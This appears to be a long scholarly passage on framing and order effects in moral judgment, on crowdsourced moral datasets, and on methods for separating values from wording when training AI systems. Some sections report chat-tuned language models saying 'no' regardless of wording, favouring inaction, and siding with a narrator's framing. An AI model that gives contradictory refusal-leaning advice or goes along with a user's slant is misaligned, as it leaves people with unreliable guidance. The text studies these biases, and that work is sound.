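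### Strength of conviction

Andow grants, for the sake of argument, that framing seldom reverses a verdict. He thinks moral philosophers should worry anyway, because they use the strength of their intuitions as well as the content. In his example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement, and both think the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and mildly about the second, and Jane feels the reverse. Their intuitions have the same content, but they will probably design different welfare systems.

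A brief order effect could have lasting results. Andow imagines a student whose weekly class on climate justice always follows one on reproductive ethics, and who therefore has weaker intuitions about what people owe to future generations. The effect might wear off by the evening, but by then the student has dismissed an argument or chosen an essay topic.

Andow's evidence only weakly supports the claim that order effects change how strongly people judge an act without changing their verdict. One of the three studies he cites asked how much control the agent had, which isn't a moral verdict. In another, on Loop, the average answer moved from 3.10 to 3.82 on a six-point scale, crossing the midpoint. The third is Wiegmann and colleagues' series of five cases, where three of the four shifts also crossed the midpoint. Only their trapdoor case shows average disapproval getting stronger without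 changing sides. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample supports the claim better, because ratings of both Drop and Push changed with order but stayed on the "morally bad" side.

Andow proposes that philosophers ignore how strong their intuitions are and use only the verdicts. They could break ties by surveying other people or by explaining one of the conflicting intuitions away. He doubts that they could fully do this, since much of the weighing of intuitions by strength is probably automatic. He doesn't mention that if confident intuitions tend to concern the more stable cases, a philosopher who ignores strength loses one of the few clues to which verdicts will stay the same.

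### Intuitions about which features matter

Some intuitionists never relied on verdicts about whole cases. W. D. Ross held it self-evident that certain facts count for or against an act, such as that it would keep a promise or harm somebody. What a person ought to do depends on the balance of all these facts, and Ross denied that anyone can know that for certain. Philip Stratton-Lake, who defends this view, predicted that the order of the cases would not change people's intuitions about what counts. He thought that even someone who approves of the act in Push would agree that the man's death counts against it.

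Andow's experiments on moral reasons, some of them described earlier, tested this prediction. He concluded that framing effects on such intuitions are minor and that the burden of proof now lies with the critics, but his data are less reassuring. In the experiment with the clearest question, participants who read Push first agreed less that saving five people is a reason to turn the trolley (*d* of about 0.7). This effect is as large as many of the order effects on verdicts about Switch. In a version of the disease problem, 92% agreed that program A's 400 deaths counted against it when the wording was "dying", compared with 74% when it was "not being saved".

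About one person in five also gave answers that, on Ross's view, conflict with each other. For example, some agreed that a death counts against pushing the man but not against turning the trolley. A surprising number rejected statements that intuitionists consider obvious, with disagreement ranging from about 6% to 40%.

Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many of these people had misread the question as asking whether the agent should act at all. He reran two of the experiments, giving some participants Andow's questions and the rest a clearer version. The clearer version first asked what the agent should do, then whether one aspect of the act, "evaluated on its own", counted for or against it. People could only agree or disagree.

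| Result | Andow's questions | Clearer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, first experiment (427 people) | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, second experiment (399 people) | 66% | 87% |
| Gave conflicting answers about the two cases, second experiment | 26% | 12% |
| Saving five counts in favor of turning the trolley, Switch first | 91% | 95% |
| The same statement, Switch after Push | 62% | 93% |

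The 29-point order effect in the left-hand column almost disappears in the right-hand column. Agreement also came close to the roughly 90% of participants who could identify the shortest of three people, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from carelessness.

This is the best evidence so far that some moral intuitions resist framing, but the new questions were rather leading. They described the death as "a negative aspect" of the act before asking whether it counted against the act, and Dabbagh acknowledges that people may have been agreeing with that description. He changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered. Because nearly everyone agreed and only two answers were available, the design also couldn't detect changes in how *strongly* people felt, which Andow thinks are the danger.

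Even if Dabbagh is right, the stable part of morality is small. Everyone who argues about Switch accepts that the five lives count in favor of turning the trolley and the one death counts against it. They disagree about how to weigh these considerations, and order and wording seem to affect that weighing. Ross's intuitionism withstands the experiments mostly because it claims no certainty about what the passer-by should do.

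### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers would say that ethics should not be based on single intuitions. They use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the judgments they hold most confidently and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever they have less reason to keep, and continues until everything fits. In the wider version of the method, the principles must also fit the person's other beliefs, including scientific ones.

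This gives each judgment the inferential support that Sinnott-Armstrong asks for, but whether it removes the instability depends on the starting points. Two people might go through the process after reading the cases in different orders. One reads Switch first, accepts it, rejects Push, and settles on the doctrine of double effect. The other reads Push first, rejects both, and settles on a rule against killing anyone to save others. Each set of beliefs is consistent, so neither person finds a conflict that would prompt them to revise, and each now has a principle to justify judgments that were affected by the order of the cases.

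That example is invented, and the evidence that such cases occur is mixed. Presentation order affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine in a 2012 study but not in a larger 2015 study.

Coherence adds support when the judgments are independent. Suppose two intuitions each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question on which neither answer is more likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that both are right is 0.64 out of 0.68, or about 94%. If they go wrong for the same reason, such as the case a person happened to read first, their agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 80%. Otsuka worries that a whole profession may share this type of error about Loop, because its members all learned the cases in the same order.

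Wide reflective equilibrium can correct for framing effects, since findings about them are among the beliefs that have to fit together. Someone who learns that people approve of Switch less after considering Push can give their own verdict on Switch less weight, reconsider it after other cases, or ask why the effect occurs. If Wiegmann and Waldmann are right that Push draws attention to the death in Switch, the lecture notes suggest that Thomson might even feel vindicated, because comparing the cases has revealed a morally relevant difference between them. But Andow's results suggest that people may attend to the death at the expense of the rescue, so the later verdict isn't necessarily better informed.

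Reflective equilibrium can still be useful despite this instability, but making judgments consistent is not enough to remove framing effects. That also requires deliberately varying the order and wording of the cases.

### If there are no moral truths

The argument so far assumes that moral verdicts are true or false. Expressivists deny this, at least in the ordinary sense. They think "turning the trolley is wrong" expresses disapproval, or a commitment not to do it, rather than describing a fact. On this view, there is no fact for an intuition to misrepresent, so it makes no sense to speak of an error rate for intuitions.

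Demaree-Cotton reports Sinnott-Armstrong's answer that people who hold such views can still call a process unacceptable even if it isn't strictly prone to error. They have good reasons to, since the passer-by can't act on both a commitment to turn the trolley and a commitment not to turn it. Most people would also refuse to defend their verdict by citing the order of a questionnaire, so the effect violates a standard they already hold. The criticism is then that people would not stand by the judgment, rather than that it is probably false.

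The easiest way to escape even that criticism is to say that "wrong" just means "I disapprove of it now". Both verdicts on Switch would then be true when the person gave them. But two people arguing about Switch would only be reporting their own feelings, so most moral disagreement would disappear.

Framing effects raise a different problem, which is that people may have no settled attitudes for their moral judgments to express. The lecture notes quote Kahneman's claim that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance." If he is right, people have no view about the 600 patients that is independent of how the choice is described, so the "saved" and "die" wordings don't distort what people really think.

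The week-to-week studies found considerable stability in people's answers, but everyone saw nearly the same text each time, so the studies can't show whether people had stable views or only stable reactions to that text. A better measure is the share of people who would give the same verdict under both versions. Based on the group percentages, that share is between 54% and 78% for the lie about the car and between 6% and 50% for the disease problem. Kahneman's claim may therefore be close to the truth about choosing between two programs for 600 strangers, but a poor description of what people think about lying to a friend.

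## Crowdsourced moral datasets

Developers teach machines moral judgment with datasets in which each answer comes from one version of a question, and usually from one occasion. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people almost always answer the surveys behind ethical AI tools only once. Keswani and colleagues call this the standard approach, and name Moral Machine and ETHICS among the collections that much later research relies on. The builders of these collections also had to choose a wording, a point of view and a list of permitted answers.

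### Moral Machine

Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each screen shows one drawing of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they find more acceptable. A session has 13 scenarios. Two scenarios test each of six contrasts, such as young against old or more lives against fewer, and the remaining one is completely random. The scenarios also vary whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

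The researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that visitors spare a group, averaged over all the other features, rather than giving a verdict on each scenario. For example, visitors are 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly, but only 6 points more likely to spare a group when doing so means staying on course rather than swerving.

The number of judges per scenario varies widely because the site draws from about 26 million combinations. The published counts imply about 8,300 distinct scenarios for the contrast between young and old, with about 700 decisions on each if visitors saw them equally often. They imply about 21 million for the contrast between more and fewer lives, with fewer than one decision for every three scenarios.

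Awad and colleagues' Moral Machine site shuffles the order of the scenarios, randomly swaps which outcome appears on the left and which on the right, and plays a short animation between scenarios to clear the visitor's mind. Their estimates were very similar whichever of the 13 positions a scenario occupied and whichever side an outcome appeared on.

These checks show that the averages are stable, but they do not show that individual answers are. If a scenario made some visitors harsher toward the next one and others equally more lenient, the average would not change. The checks also compare scenarios by position, such as fifth against first, while the order effects on Switch depend on *which* case came before. The site draws at random from so many scenarios that it rarely shows anyone the same one twice, so its data provide little evidence about whether people would repeat their answers.

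Two other features of the site may have affected the answers. Visitors saw drawings without text unless they clicked for a written description, and those who clicked showed larger effects. Awad and colleagues infer that their study may have underestimated people's preferences, although visitors who clicked probably differ from those who didn't. The site also opened in English only and added nine languages later, so many early visitors probably judged the scenarios in a foreign language.

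### Stories, rules and forum posts

The other main collections use text. ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), contains more than 130,000 examples. In the part on everyday morality, a model predicts whether the narrator of a first-person story clearly did something wrong. Online workers wrote the short stories, and the longer ones come from Reddit.

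Social Chemistry, by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues (2020), records rules of thumb instead of verdicts. Workers read a one-line description of an everyday situation and wrote a rule that applied to it, such as that it is rude to make a lot of noise early in the morning. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model they released in 2021, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges about 1.7 million judgments from ETHICS, Social Chemistry and several similar sources.

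The Reddit stories come from a forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Commenters use one of five standard acronyms to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*). Scruples, a collection by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, contains 32,000 of these posts with the commenters' verdicts.

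| Collection | What people judged | Judges per item | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Two drawings of a crash | From hundreds to none | Averages over many scenarios |
| ETHICS (everyday morality) | A first-person story | Several workers, or many forum users | Agreed verdicts, with disputed stories left out |
| Social Chemistry | A one-line situation | One writer per rule | The writer's own words |
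| Commonsense Norm Bank | Items from other collections | As in the original collection | The original labels, converted to a few common formats |
| Scruples | A forum post by someone in the conflict | Whoever chose to comment | The commenters' verdicts |

Leaving out disputed stories is a deliberate choice. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS with about 78,000 examples, also excludes examples on which judges disagreed. The kidney studies partly support this choice, because people almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed. But a high score on these datasets doesn't show how a model handles close cases, where people's answers shift most. Agreement among people who all read the same wording also doesn't show that they would agree if the wording were different.

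Many of the one-line situations in Social Chemistry are titles of forum posts or confessions. The person who wrote the title decided what the situation was about, and the worker who wrote the rule saw only the title. Merging collections, as Delphi's developers did, adds judgments but cannot remove a slant that the original wording introduced.

A more serious problem with the forum posts is that the narrator chose which facts to include, what to put first and how to describe the other person, who never gets to reply. Unlike the order of two trolley cases in an experiment, these choices were not randomized, and the data don't show what verdict the same conflict would have received if the other party had posted it. Commenters can also read one another's verdicts before giving their own, so their judgments are not independent.

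### Adding a third answer

Moral Machine did not let visitors say that a car should ignore a feature such as sex, age or wealth. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray thought this explained why people seemed to want cars to favor women, the young and the rich. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they put the questions to 2,352 new participants in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

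The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine results, with 87.7% of participants saving women. When participants could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. A second study, with 843 Americans, replaced that option with one stating that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% chose the new option.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, replying to Bigman and Gray, objected that the first study's third option had a framing problem of its own, because it avoided the word "kill" while the other two options used it. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been an equally valid but much less attractive description. They also noted that for half of the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points between the first study and the second. Some of that fall may be due to the different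 participants, since the first study used near-representative samples and the second used an online convenience sample.

Awad and colleagues had unpublished data from a different method. After making their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The table shows the most common answer under each method.

| Method | Men or women | Young or old | High or low status |
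|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Save women | Save the young | Save higher status |
| Three options | Treat equally | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Sliders | Treat equally | Save the young | Treat equally |

The sliders were not neutral either, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices. Visitors who anchored on that starting point would have appeared to confirm those choices. This makes the social status result more convincing, because visitors moved away from their earlier choices despite the anchor. For age, the starting point may help explain why the sliders agreed with the forced choices and not with Bigman and Gray, who found that about 80% of participants wanted equal treatment.

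Adding a third option changes the question, not just its framing. Someone can consistently think that a car should ignore gender and that, if it had to choose, it should save the women. The forced choice also records slight and strong preferences as the same answer. Choosing to save women when there is no option to ignore gender therefore doesn't show that people want this as a policy. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that used them.

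The respondent's position in the scenario also matters. Moral Machine asks visitors to judge a crash from outside. In earlier surveys, described in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, three of the same researchers asked nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. Participants said that a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put its occupants first. These answers are compatible, because the first is about what is right for everyone and the second is about what the buyer wants. But a developer who used purchase preferences as moral labels would train a car to protect its owner.

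### When the majority answer reverses

Many datasets record only the majority answer from several people. The wording of the disease problem can reverse that majority, even among philosophers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble after the "die" wording and 32% after the "saved" wording. The table gives the chances for panels of judges drawn from that population, if each panel reads only one wording and the judges answer independently.

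| Result | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 judges choose the gamble | 93% | 19% |
| Majority of 101 judges choose the gamble | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| At least 4 of 5 judges choose the gamble | 72% | 4% |
| At least 4 of 5 judges choose the safe program | 1% | 49% |

With five judges per wording, the two labels would be opposites about three-quarters of the time. Hiring more judges makes opposite labels more common, because a larger panel reduces sampling error but not the bias from the wording that all its judges read.

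Dropping disputed items doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer kept only items on which at least four of five judges agreed, this one would be kept with the gamble as its label 72% of the time under one wording, and with the safe program as its label 49% of the time under the other. In each case the developer would see a consensus and have no reason to suspect the wording.

Changing the order of the cases reverses the majority verdict only when the acceptance rates for the two orders fall on opposite sides of 50%. This happened with Switch in the five-case series from Göttingen. In the experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, large majorities accepted Switch in both orders, so a majority vote would record the same answer each time and hide a 16-point effect. The stored label can therefore make a framing effect look like a complete reversal or conceal it, and readers can't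 tell from the label alone which has happened.

### Language models and the word "no"

Developers train current chatbots on web text and on people's ratings of their answers, so nobody can trace the chatbots' moral verdicts to one of these datasets. Rewording a dilemma still changes their verdicts, sometimes in ways that it does not change people's.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with people. The first of its four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to the models and to 285 Americans (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and they tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

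404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma in which a person is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether to leave the call and help, and in the other it is whether to stay on the call. Answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice. In dilemmas based on Reddit posts, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

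Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text showed neither bias, while the one its developer had tuned as a chatbot showed both. The third, Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, also showed neither. This suggests that the tendency to say "no" comes from chatbot training and not from human moral judgments. Raters probably miss it partly because they see one answer at a time, so they can't tell when a model that said "no" would also have said "no" to the opposite question. But the comparison covers only one family of models and these two biases, so Centaur could still have learned people's order effects or their response to "saved" and "die".

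Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

When a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", the cause could be the word itself, its position on the page, or a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million calls.

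For a dilemma about one possible action, *p*₊ is the chance that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it, and *p*₋ is the chance that it does so when "no" means endorsing it.

- The model's stance is *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1, which runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favor).
- Its bias is *p*₊ − *p*₋, which is negative if the model leans toward "no".

A model that answers "no" 80% of the time to both questions has a *p*₊ of 0.2 and a *p*₋ of 0.8, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.6. It would appear firmly against the action if asked only whether it approved, and firmly in favor if asked only whether it opposed the action.

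Huang measured the bias with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two results is the bias due to the word, and half the difference is the bias due to its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the bias with "yes" first was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. To check for other sources of bias, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning was almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it.

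A developer who checked these two models by reversing the question would therefore have rejected Sonnet 4.5 and passed Luna. Longer reasoning reduced several of these biases but did not reliably remove them. Luna's pull toward the affirmative fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias, although a few small ones would appear by chance among so many estimates.

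### Retelling the same conflict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how retelling a whole story affects language models' judgments of who was at fault. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had a separate model rewrite them without changing the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the original conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault. The table, from March 2026, shows how often the verdict on a rewritten post differed from the verdict on the original.

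| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same post three times) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| A sentence hinting at who was right | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

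The first row shows how often verdicts changed when the same question was asked again, a baseline that most studies of human framing effects lack. Small edits changed no more verdicts than asking again did, while changing the point of view affected about three times as many. In large samples of people, replacing "you" with a named stranger has had little or no effect. The comparison is loose because the rewriting also removed the forum's jargon, and with it some signs of the narrator's character, and nobody gave the rewritten posts to human judges.

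The last row probably overstates the effect. Without instructions, the models gave advice instead of a verdict, and another model had to classify that advice. Two people who did the same classification agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, too large a drop for random classification errors to explain. Huang's models also answered in free text, and their answers closely matched their ratings on a graded scale. But Huang asked them to choose between two courses of action, so free text causes less trouble when the question is specific.

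Adding a single sentence could also lead models to blame the narrator. In one post, the narrator had tried to discourage an anxious girlfriend from drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault, but three blamed the narrator when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question. Verdicts that no one was at fault were the least stable, changing 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

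Making a model more consistent on one kind of test does not necessarily help on another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model itself scored. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But on posts told from both sides of a conflict, the model still sided with the narrator in 44.0% of cases, down only slightly from 45.3%. It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

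## Learning moral values when presentation affects the answers

Developers can treat wording and order as nuisance variables, which are factors that affect people's answers but aren't what the developers want to measure. To do this, they randomly assign each person a version of the question, record the version with the answer, and estimate the version's effect separately from the effect of the case itself. Most of the text collections in the previous section don't allow this because they store only one version of each question.

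### Separating a verdict from its wording

The estimating can be done with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a verdict (the logarithm of the odds, as in the kidney studies). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 79% chance has log-odds of about 1.32. The model adds up four terms:

log-odds of a verdict = value term + frame term + position term + person term

The value term measures how strongly the facts of the case favor the verdict. The frame term is the shift due to wording, the position term is the shift due to where the case came in the sequence, and the person term measures how much more inclined than average this person is to give the verdict. After fitting the model, the developer keeps the value term and discards the frame and position terms. The person term may reflect real differences in values, so a developer who wants to know what a particular person thinks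 should keep it.

For example, in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble after the "die" wording and 32% after the "saved" wording. The table shows what a model would learn from different collections of these answers.

| Data collected | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| "Die" wording only | 79% |
| "Saved" wording only | 32% |
| Four "die" answers for every "saved" answer | 70% |
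| Equal numbers, simple average | 56% |
| Equal numbers, midpoint of the log-odds | 57% |

The log-odds are 1.32 under one wording and −0.75 under the other. Their midpoint is 0.29, or 57%, and the frame term shifts the log-odds by 1.04 in either direction. The third row is probably the most realistic danger, because question writers may produce an 80:20 mix unintentionally if they find one wording more natural. The resulting 70% then looks like an ordinary fact about opinion.

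The developer also needs a lot of balanced data. With 100 people per wording, the 95% confidence interval around the midpoint runs from about 49% to 65%, so the developer could not be sure that a majority favored the gamble.

Adding the terms together assumes that each one shifts every case by the same amount. This is false for order, because reading Push first changes verdicts on Switch far more than reading Switch first changes verdicts on Push. A single position term would therefore be too small for Switch and too large for Push. The model needs a separate term for each pairing of a case with the one before it, which requires far more data, since even ten cases make 90 ordered pairs.

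When people choose between two options, a developer can model their choices with a bonus for whichever option comes first. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge other models' answers, treats display order this way and traces the idea to statistical work from 1977. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives A about 60% with the order effect removed. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025), an economics paper, applies a similar idea to marketing, where framing an option raises its value to the buyer.

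### Whether 57% is anyone's view

Two different populations would produce the philosophers' answers. In one, 32 people in 100 always choose the gamble, 21 always choose the safe program, and 47 choose the gamble under the "die" wording and the safe program under the "saved" wording. In the other, every person has a 79% chance of choosing the gamble under the "die" wording and a 32% chance under the "saved" wording.

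The 57% figure describes individuals only in the population of waverers, where it is each person's inclination under an imaginary wording halfway between the two real ones. Asking people the same version again would distinguish the two populations, because only the waverers would change their answers.

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) offer a different figure for the fixed types. They assume that the wording never pushes anyone in the unexpected direction, so anyone who takes the gamble under the "saved" wording would also take it under the "die" wording, and anyone who chooses the safe program under the "die" wording would choose it under the "saved" wording too. On that assumption, 32 people consistently prefer the gamble and 21 consistently prefer the safe program, so 60% of the consistent people prefer the gamble. An even mix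 of wordings pulls the average toward 50%, because the people who follow the wording split equally between the options. Goldin and Reck point out that this pull toward 50% could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

The 60% figure has a clearer meaning than the 57% figure, but it leaves out the 47 people whose choices followed the wording. If they have a preference of their own, the share of the whole population that prefers the gamble could be anywhere from 32% to 79%. If some people also choose the opposite of what the wording encourages, the possible range is 11% to 100%.

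People whose answers change with the presentation may not want the same things as people who answer consistently. In Goldin and Reck's data on pension plans, employees who were more sensitive to whether the plan enrolled them by default were also more likely to prefer being enrolled, so the consistent employees were not typical of the rest.

The midpoint also depends on which versions the developer includes. In DeKay's experiment on risky choices, the midpoint between the "saved" and "die" wordings is 30% choosing the gamble when the descriptions are complete, but 73% when they mention only the bad side of the certain option and the good side of the gamble. Both pairs are balanced between "saved" and "die". The midpoint is neutral only if the versions shift answers equally in opposite directions, and showing each version to the same number of people does not ensure that.

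### Why the data cannot identify the nuisance

Adding 1 to the value term and subtracting 1 from each frame term leaves every prediction in the example unchanged. The 57% figure comes from the modeler's convention that the two frame terms sum to zero, which can't be tested against the answers.

Newer methods for learning from human feedback have the same gap. *BA-DPO* (2026) builds on a 2024 model in which each evaluator adds a personal bonus or penalty to one group of items. Comparisons within a group show which items are better, while comparisons between groups show the evaluators' biases. But if every evaluator favors a group by the same amount, the answers are the same as they would be if that group really were better. The data can show how evaluators' biases differ, but estimating the bias they share requires an assumption, such as that the biases average to zero.

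Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this point. They describe a person as a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (the procedure, biases included, that turns wants into actions). An observer sees only the actions. For any pattern of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function.

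Consider someone who takes the safe program under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording. At least three explanations fit.

- The person wants as many people as possible to live and is misled by the wording.
- The person is perfectly rational and simply wants to take the safe program when the question mentions saving and the gamble when it mentions dying.
- The person wants the reverse of this and always fails to get it.

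Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. The second and third explanations are among the simplest, because they need only a description of the person's behavior and a trivial planner. The sensible explanation is longer because it has to describe both the values and the bias. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite values that is about as simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because the simplicity of a description depends on the programming language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the claim fails in some contrived languages.

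The result is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people go wrong, and no developer is in that position. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that they share assumptions that can't be learned from behavior alone. For example, nearly everyone would assume that replacing a word with a synonym should not change a moral judgment about killing.

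Goldin and Reck's first condition, that a person's preference does not depend on the frame, is harder to assume in other cases. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season is a reason for the preference. When reading Push first changes a verdict on Switch, the order might be as irrelevant as the choice between synonyms. But if Horne and Livengood are right that people learn from earlier cases, reading Push might instead give people a reason to change their verdict, as the season does. Removing the position term would then discard what they had learned.

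The sex of a crash victim raises the same question. Most people in Bigman and Gray's study saved women over men when they had to choose, so a regression would find a large effect of sex, but it couldn't show whether that effect was a value or a prejudice. Someone who thinks cars should ignore sex would remove the effect, as they would remove a framing effect. Both are moral decisions, but removing the effect of sex is much more contested.

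Methods that look automatic also involve deciding which factors are irrelevant. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for features that influence a reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people will prefer. It then selects the features that "appear unrelated to substantive response quality" and retrains the reward model to ignore them. This is fairly harmless for formatting, but for moral questions, deciding what is unrelated to quality is most of the difficulty. The developer should therefore publish the list of factors treated as irrelevant and keep the raw answers, so that others can refit the model with a different list.

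Another way to choose which factors to ignore is to ask people. Most would say that the order of the questions should not affect their answers. This method is sensible, but it assumes that what people say about their verdicts has more authority than the verdicts themselves.

Randomizing also does not remove an error that every version shares. Goldin and Reck give the example of choices that always involve an immediate reward, where varying the default option cannot reveal that people are too impatient. Likewise, if every wording of Switch leads readers to overlook the same fact, the value term will be wrong even though the frame terms are correct.

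### The limit on accuracy

Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time and the other answer 15% of the time. The chance that their answers agree across two sessions is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%. The best prediction is always the usual answer, which is right 85% of the time. A model can score higher than 85% on this item only by luck, unless it has information about the occasion, such as which wording the person read.

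This is close to the 86% to 88% that Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial kidney choices.

Estimating the limit from retest agreement is less reliable. If half of a group gives its usual answer 70% of the time and the other half never varies, the average limit is still 85%, but the average agreement is 79%. Assuming that everyone is equally consistent would then give a limit of 88%. Developers need to estimate each person's stability separately, using more than two answers per person.

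A model that does not know who is answering has a lower maximum accuracy. For one of the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, so such a model can be right about that pair at most 53% of the time. Individuals gave their usual answer to the pair 86.4% of the time. The gap between 53% and 86% comes from disagreement between people, and the gap between 86% and 100% comes from individuals changing their answers.

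Ordinary accuracy scores can also reward a model for learning a framing effect. If a developer tests models on the philosophers' answers, with the two wordings in equal numbers, a model that predicts the gamble under "die" and the safe program under "saved" is right 73.5% of the time. A model that ignores the wording is right at most 55.5% of the time, by always predicting the gamble. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore favor the model that copies the bias. Scoring agreement across versions separately avoids this, though a model can still give the same wrong answer to every version.

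### When earlier answers determine the next question

Asking people about dozens of dilemmas is slow and expensive, so some developers use active learning, in which an algorithm uses a person's answers so far to pick the next question that should be most informative. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that this assumes that people's preferences are stable and unaffected by question order, that the algorithm uses the right kind of model, and that the answers are not too noisy.

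They tested the assumptions on simulated people, each of whom gave every feature of a case a fixed weight and chose the option with the higher total. They evaluated two active methods against random questions over 5 to 50 comparisons. One method picked the question closest to the person's estimated point of indifference. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the question expected to reduce the algorithm's uncertainty the most.

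| Violation | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights change partway through, few features | Bayesian method recovers quickly and beats random questions |
| Weights change partway through, many features | Both active methods often do no better than random questions, and sometimes worse |
| The person follows if-then rules or uses information the algorithm lacks | Little or no advantage when the mismatch is large |
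| Noise added after the person has weighed the options | Bayesian method still better, even with a lot of noise |
| The weights themselves vary from question to question | Almost no advantage |

Active methods lose the most when preferences change late, because they base each new question on earlier answers that no longer apply. Boerstler and colleagues worry that the close cases that reveal most about a person's values also get the least stable answers. The fourth row is reassuring on this point, because noise in close cases alone does not make the method fail.

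The simulations do not cover order effects like those found with Push and Switch, because Keswani and colleagues changed each simulated person's weights once, at a set time, regardless of the questions. With real people, the question that the algorithm selects may itself change the next answer. The algorithm also chooses each question based on earlier answers, so the order is no longer random and the position term becomes hard to separate from the value term. A developer could reduce these problems by mixing in some randomly chosen questions and repeating a few early ones at the end.

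Keswani and colleagues suggest disregarding the first few answers, giving recent answers more weight, or allowing for more complicated ways of deciding. They note that most of these fixes require knowing in advance how people's preferences vary.

### Unstable ratings of chatbots' answers

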